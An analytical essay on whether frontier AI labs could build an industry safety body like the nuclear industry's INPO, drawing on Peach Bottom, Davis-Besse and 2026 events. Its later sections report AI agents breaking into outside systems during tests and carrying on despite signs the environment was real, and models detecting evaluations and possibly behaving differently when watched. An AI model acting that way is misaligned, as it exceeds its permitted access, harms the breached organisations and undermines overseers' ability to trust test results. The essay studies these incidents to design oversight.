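In 2002 Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, turned out to have a corroded reactor lid. Scram counts give no warning of such damage, because a plant can run smoothly while the metal corrodes. INPO afterwards wrote a set of principles for safety culture. This was a reasonable response, but INPO still had the difficulty it had met at Peach Bottom of telling from outside how people at a plant behave between visits.

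Outsiders have trouble judging how well INPO does this, because it keeps its reports secret. INPO officials defended the secrecy to GAO, saying that plant staff would be less candid if the public could read what they told evaluators. They also expected that publication would make companies defensive and lead them to aim only at meeting the rules, since a report that measures a plant against excellence will always list shortcomings.

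This argument has some merit, but Peach Bottom fits it poorly. Philadelphia Electric was defensive for years while INPO's criticism stayed private, and Austin resigned after Pate's letter became public. Secrecy also hindered other authorities. Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files so he could judge whether the plant should reopen. The company appealed, and the state did not get access until February 1989.

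GAO also found that about twelve times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private. In one case, relief valves at three plants had the wrong settings. Plants had to report such events to the NRC, so much of the factual information was public anyway, but the public could not see that the NRC thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

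The Critical Mass Energy Project had meanwhile sued the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain INPO's reports on operating experience. It lost on 21 August 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish (Environmental Law Reporter, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

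### An INPO for offshore oil

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, INPO had a chance to recommend itself to another industry. Pate and Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, appeared before the presidential commission on the oil spill that August, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the chapter *Safety is not proprietary* of its report, the commission argued that the oil and gas industry had to transform its own safety culture. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that the commission recommended a safety institute similar to INPO and a new independent government agency to oversee drilling safety. The commission wanted the institute to supplement government oversight, which fits what had happened at Peach Bottom.

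### The reactor start-ups of 2026

INPO now has about 300 staff and some 60 people on loan from the industry. It monitors plants continuously as well as visiting them. In January 2026, Place told Gallier that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category that needed the least attention. Ho Nieh, chair of the NRC, told Camacho in April that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

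Nieh has also used the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. The NRC has cut inspections on similar grounds before. In 1982 it reduced one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Every company with a plant belonged to INPO then, and every utility with one still does, but dozens of newcomers now want to build reactors. Nine companies were in a Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July 2026. In April only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

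Some of the others were open to joining. Oklo hoped to do so as early as 2026, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership in INPO's programmes was possible. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit, because INPO's model might not suit small reactors and the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee them. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said start-ups want to make money and tend to regard INPO as more red tape because they have not seen it save anyone money. Place replied that even a very simple scram costs a plant roughly $10 million. He acknowledged to Gallier that developers also have designs to protect, and said INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them.

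Many of these companies have designed reactors but not built them, so their being outside INPO may not matter much yet. The pilot projects are more pressing. They run under the Department of Energy's authorisation, and in January INPO had not decided what part, if any, it would play in them. A company that later seeks an ordinary commercial licence from the NRC will have to meet the training rule, which would give it at least one reason to deal with INPO.

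## Could AI companies build an INPO? The argument from 2023 to 2026

The reactor start-ups are entering an industry that already has INPO, but frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, would have to create an equivalent. In 2023 David Manheim argued for building a safety culture in AI. The comparison with nuclear power reached the news in October 2026, when David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and explained why in The Atlantic.

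### Robinson and Bhardwaj

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks from its models. He objected that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. One of his examples was that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

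He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of safeguards and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. At OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026).

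OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also tightening security where it tests models, using more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Constantin reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that same week because it had failed the company's safety tests, which gave Pusateri's claim some support. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as failing, whereas the Kemeny Commission had wanted independent evaluators to judge nuclear companies.

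Talking Points Memo editor Josh Marshall writes in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Robinson led the people who explained OpenAI's models to outsiders, so he is a good witness to how fast the company moved and whom it hired, but a weaker one on which technical safeguards would work.

Robinson does not seem to be asking for an INPO. The accounts of his essay by Bot Mutiny, Constantin and Japan Today mention nuclear plants in general but not INPO or Wilkinson. He wrote that the debate had to go beyond rules and laws to the culture inside the labs, but also that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. According to Marshall, his basic argument in a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein was that government regulation is necessary, so his model is at least as much the NRC as INPO.

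Akhil Bhardwaj's October 2026 article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, comes closer to INPO. Bhardwaj argued that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", a phrase that echoes the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. He offered the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint but said government regulation was also essential. Both he and Robinson appear to base their arguments on INPO as an institution rather than on Wilkinson personally.

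### An incident taken through INPO's steps

Several incidents of the kind an AI version of INPO would handle became public in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. No AI version of INPO existed, but the example below shows how INPO's steps might apply to an incident like Anthropic's.

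The lab would first report what the test was for, what should have kept the model off the internet, who had checked those safeguards, how long the model was loose and how somebody noticed. It could leave out how the model was built, since rivals would not need to know that to avoid the same mistake. It could also leave out how the model got into the other system, since criminals might want to know.

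Analysts would then compare the report with others and work out what had gone wrong. In Anthropic's case, they would find that people had connected a test to the internet by mistake, and that the models had carried on despite evidence that their surroundings were real. The first fault resembles the closed valves at Three Mile Island, which somebody should have found before the plant needed them. The second has no close equivalent in a power station.

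The recommendations would differ for the two faults. For the first, the analysts could tell every lab to have someone other than the test's designer confirm before each run that the test cannot reach outside systems. They could also require a named person to watch the run, with the authority to stop it. For the second, they could say much less, because nobody has a reliable way to train the behaviour out. They might tell labs to assume that a model will not stop by itself.

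At the next evaluation, a team that included engineers from other labs would watch staff set up a test, preferably at night, and see whether anyone made the check. If nobody did, the team would tell the lab's chief executive, and the heads of the other labs would hear about it too. Nobody carried out this kind of evaluation after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

The companies' disclosure dates do not establish that a prompt report from the first lab would have spared the others, because they do not show whose models got out first. If all the incidents happened before anyone noticed one of them, no lab could have warned the others in time.

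OpenAI's incidents suggest how long the delay can be. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed were OpenAI's had sent traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. By October, OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records for similar activity, which cost more than $500,000 a day, Bot Mutiny reported. A reactor crew knows at once when the reactor scrams, but a lab may have to search its records to find its accidents, so it would need much better monitoring before it could report them.

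### Rivals inspecting rivals

Unlike most utilities in 1980, the labs compete for customers. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance even to consider big changes.

Competition also changes what it means for labs to be hostages of each other. Shared fate gives a lab a reason to restrain a careless rival, but Bhardwaj also describes a pressure to imitate one. If one lab pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, or may take its unsafe release as permission for their own. A utility never had to run its reactor worse because its neighbour did.

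Some simple algebra shows how the two pressures interact. Suppose there are N labs, and an accident at any of them costs each lab an amount L. Inspection lowers each lab's chance of causing an accident by a small amount d, and costs that lab c, which includes any ground it loses to rivals. If every lab accepts inspection, each is better off by about:

N × d × L − c

A lab that stays out while the others take part saves c and gives up only d × L. If c is between d × L and N × d × L, every lab would therefore like the others to be inspected but not to be inspected itself. There are only a handful of frontier labs, compared with dozens of utilities, which narrows that range and makes free-riding less tempting. But the race between labs raises c, and if c is greater than N × d × L, the labs do not want an INPO.

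A lab does not fall behind its rivals if they accept the same delay, so universal membership matters even more for AI than it did for nuclear power. An AI body would have to bring in companies that dislike one another, and an American one would probably not include Chinese labs.

INPO's history offers some encouragement, since it survived the sale of many reactors to companies in competitive markets. But by then it was two decades old and its members had learned to put up with it. Reactors also all produce the same electricity, whereas a lab's methods are much of what it has to sell. Labs guard such information closely. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI would be reluctant to let an engineer on loan from Google into its test environment. An INPO for AI could rely on more permanent staff and fewer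 borrowed ones, and let visitors see how a lab handles tests and incidents but not how it trains its models. It would then lose some of what INPO gains when engineers take lessons back to their own companies.

### Who would stand behind it

When Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom, the NRC closed the plant. A lab that ignored an AI INPO would have less to fear, since the United States has no agency that licenses frontier models and could shut the lab down. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, AI executives met President Trump at the White House and afterwards announced self-regulation measures, including internal controls and the use of outside analysts. TechCrunch, in Bot Mutiny's summary, described the pledge they signed as hastily written and non-binding. Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI and has called the talk of danger a "hoax", according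 to Japan Today.

Other critics object to the labs taking on the job at all. In an essay republished by nuclear-news as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Matt Stoller argued that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. He accepts that AI products may be very dangerous, perhaps even to human survival, but thinks ordinary law could manage them if the authorities held the people in charge to rules such as those on negligence and fraud.

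Stoller's remedy could supply part of what is missing. If courts made labs pay for the damage their models did, the labs would want insurance, and an insurer could demand to see the evaluations, as the utilities' insurer NEIL did. A bad report could then cost a lab money. The remedy would not stop a dangerous test already running, and it would do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for. A regulator with the power to stop work would do more, and a government could create one alongside an industry body.

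### People who know how

INPO could draw on people whom the Navy had spent decades training at public expense and who already agreed on what a well-run plant looked like. No comparable group has spent a career running frontier AI safely. Robinson counted himself among OpenAI's longest-tenured employees after only three and a half years.

Robinson argues that the knowledge exists in other industries and that labs should hire people who have it. An airline accident investigator could teach a lab how to question people after a mistake without making them hide the next one. But hiring naval veterans did not prevent Metropolitan Edison's accident at Three Mile Island, and the veterans at INPO at least understood the plants they checked. A reactor engineer at an AI lab would not understand the software or know which of its oddities mattered. The obvious solution is a mixed team in which people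 from older industries decide how to inspect and people who have built models judge the findings, but most people who have built models work for the labs or did until recently.

### Procedures without understanding

A deeper problem is that nobody knows what a well-run AI lab looks like the way engineers knew what a well-run reactor looked like. The crew at Three Mile Island did not understand what was happening to their core, but the physics was known, and better training could have taught it to them. Robinson calls the industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". Marshall goes further and suspects that the idea of alignment, meaning AI that behaves as people expect or in line with human values, may make no sense.

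Under those conditions a borrowed procedure can become a ritual. A lab could hold a safety meeting before every launch, complete a long checklist and collect signatures from five departments without anyone knowing whether the model was safer as a result. The Kemeny Commission found nuclear companies mistaking compliance for safety even though their technology was much better understood than AI is. Rickover's warning against copying only part of his method also applies, since a lab cannot teach its staff the reason for a step that nobody understands.

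Defenders of trial and error could add that slow planning only guards against failures somebody can foresee. When a technology is this poorly understood, releasing it carefully and watching what happens may be the only way to learn. This argument has some merit, and Rickover also learned from small faults. But he decided when each reactor could start, and he kept prototypes on land where crews could make mistakes.

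The objection is weaker for the ordinary parts of a lab's work. A lab does not need a theory of alignment to check whether a test is connected to the internet, keep usable records or call the owner of a system its agent has entered. OpenAI's promised improvements to security and monitoring mostly fall in this category. An AI INPO could start with these practices, but good marks on them could wrongly reassure people about the rest of the lab's work, as a good scram record could have done at Davis-Besse.

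### Models that notice the inspector

Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported evidence for the first point in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may not be behaving well for that reason, but the suspicion makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

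INPO never had to inspect a machine that could recognize a test and behave differently during it, though it did have to inspect crews that could. The Navy's inspectors kept up their monitor watches for longer than crews could stay on their best behavior, but that is unlikely to work on a model. Inspectors could instead examine records of the model's ordinary work, which contain no staged test for it to detect. They could also spend more of their time on the staff, checking whether anyone reads the monitor's alarms and what happens when an engineer wants to stop a run the day before a launch. INPO's plant evaluations were mainly about people, so this part of its method would suffer less than a method that relied on testing models.

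### The antitrust suits

Rivals who meet to discuss how they run their businesses also risk legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown in AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

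That complaint is about holding back products, which is different from sharing a report about a badly connected test. An INPO for AI would face more legal difficulty if it told its members to delay a model and they all complied. INPO had no power to close a plant. The same limit would probably make an AI version easier to defend in court, but it would also leave the organization unable to compel a stubborn member. A government agency could order the labs to stop without any agreement among competitors. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption for the labs but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough to let the labs exchange incident reports.

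### Bombs and power stations

Some objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology are about nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count bomb material, which is scarce and hard to make, while anyone who has a model's files can copy them. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits who may have powerful AI. It matters less for an INPO, whose members invite inspectors in and have no reason to hide that they own a model.

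The comparison with power stations has its own weaknesses. A reactor stays in one place and does much the same thing for forty years, whereas a lab may replace its best model within months. An evaluation every 17 months, INPO's interval in 1991, could therefore miss several generations of models. A utility can shut down a faulty plant, but a lab that has published a model's files cannot recall them if it finds a fault. Evaluators would have to visit more often and pay most attention to the weeks before a release.

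### What the labs have now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to support safety research and spread good practice. INPO does similar work when it writes standards and circulates lessons, but the founders did not set up the Forum to send teams to inspect and rate one another's labs. The White House pledge mentions outside analysts. Whether they come to resemble INPO's evaluators depends on who chooses them, whether they can watch ordinary work as well as finished models, and whether a lab's rivals and insurers learn their findings.
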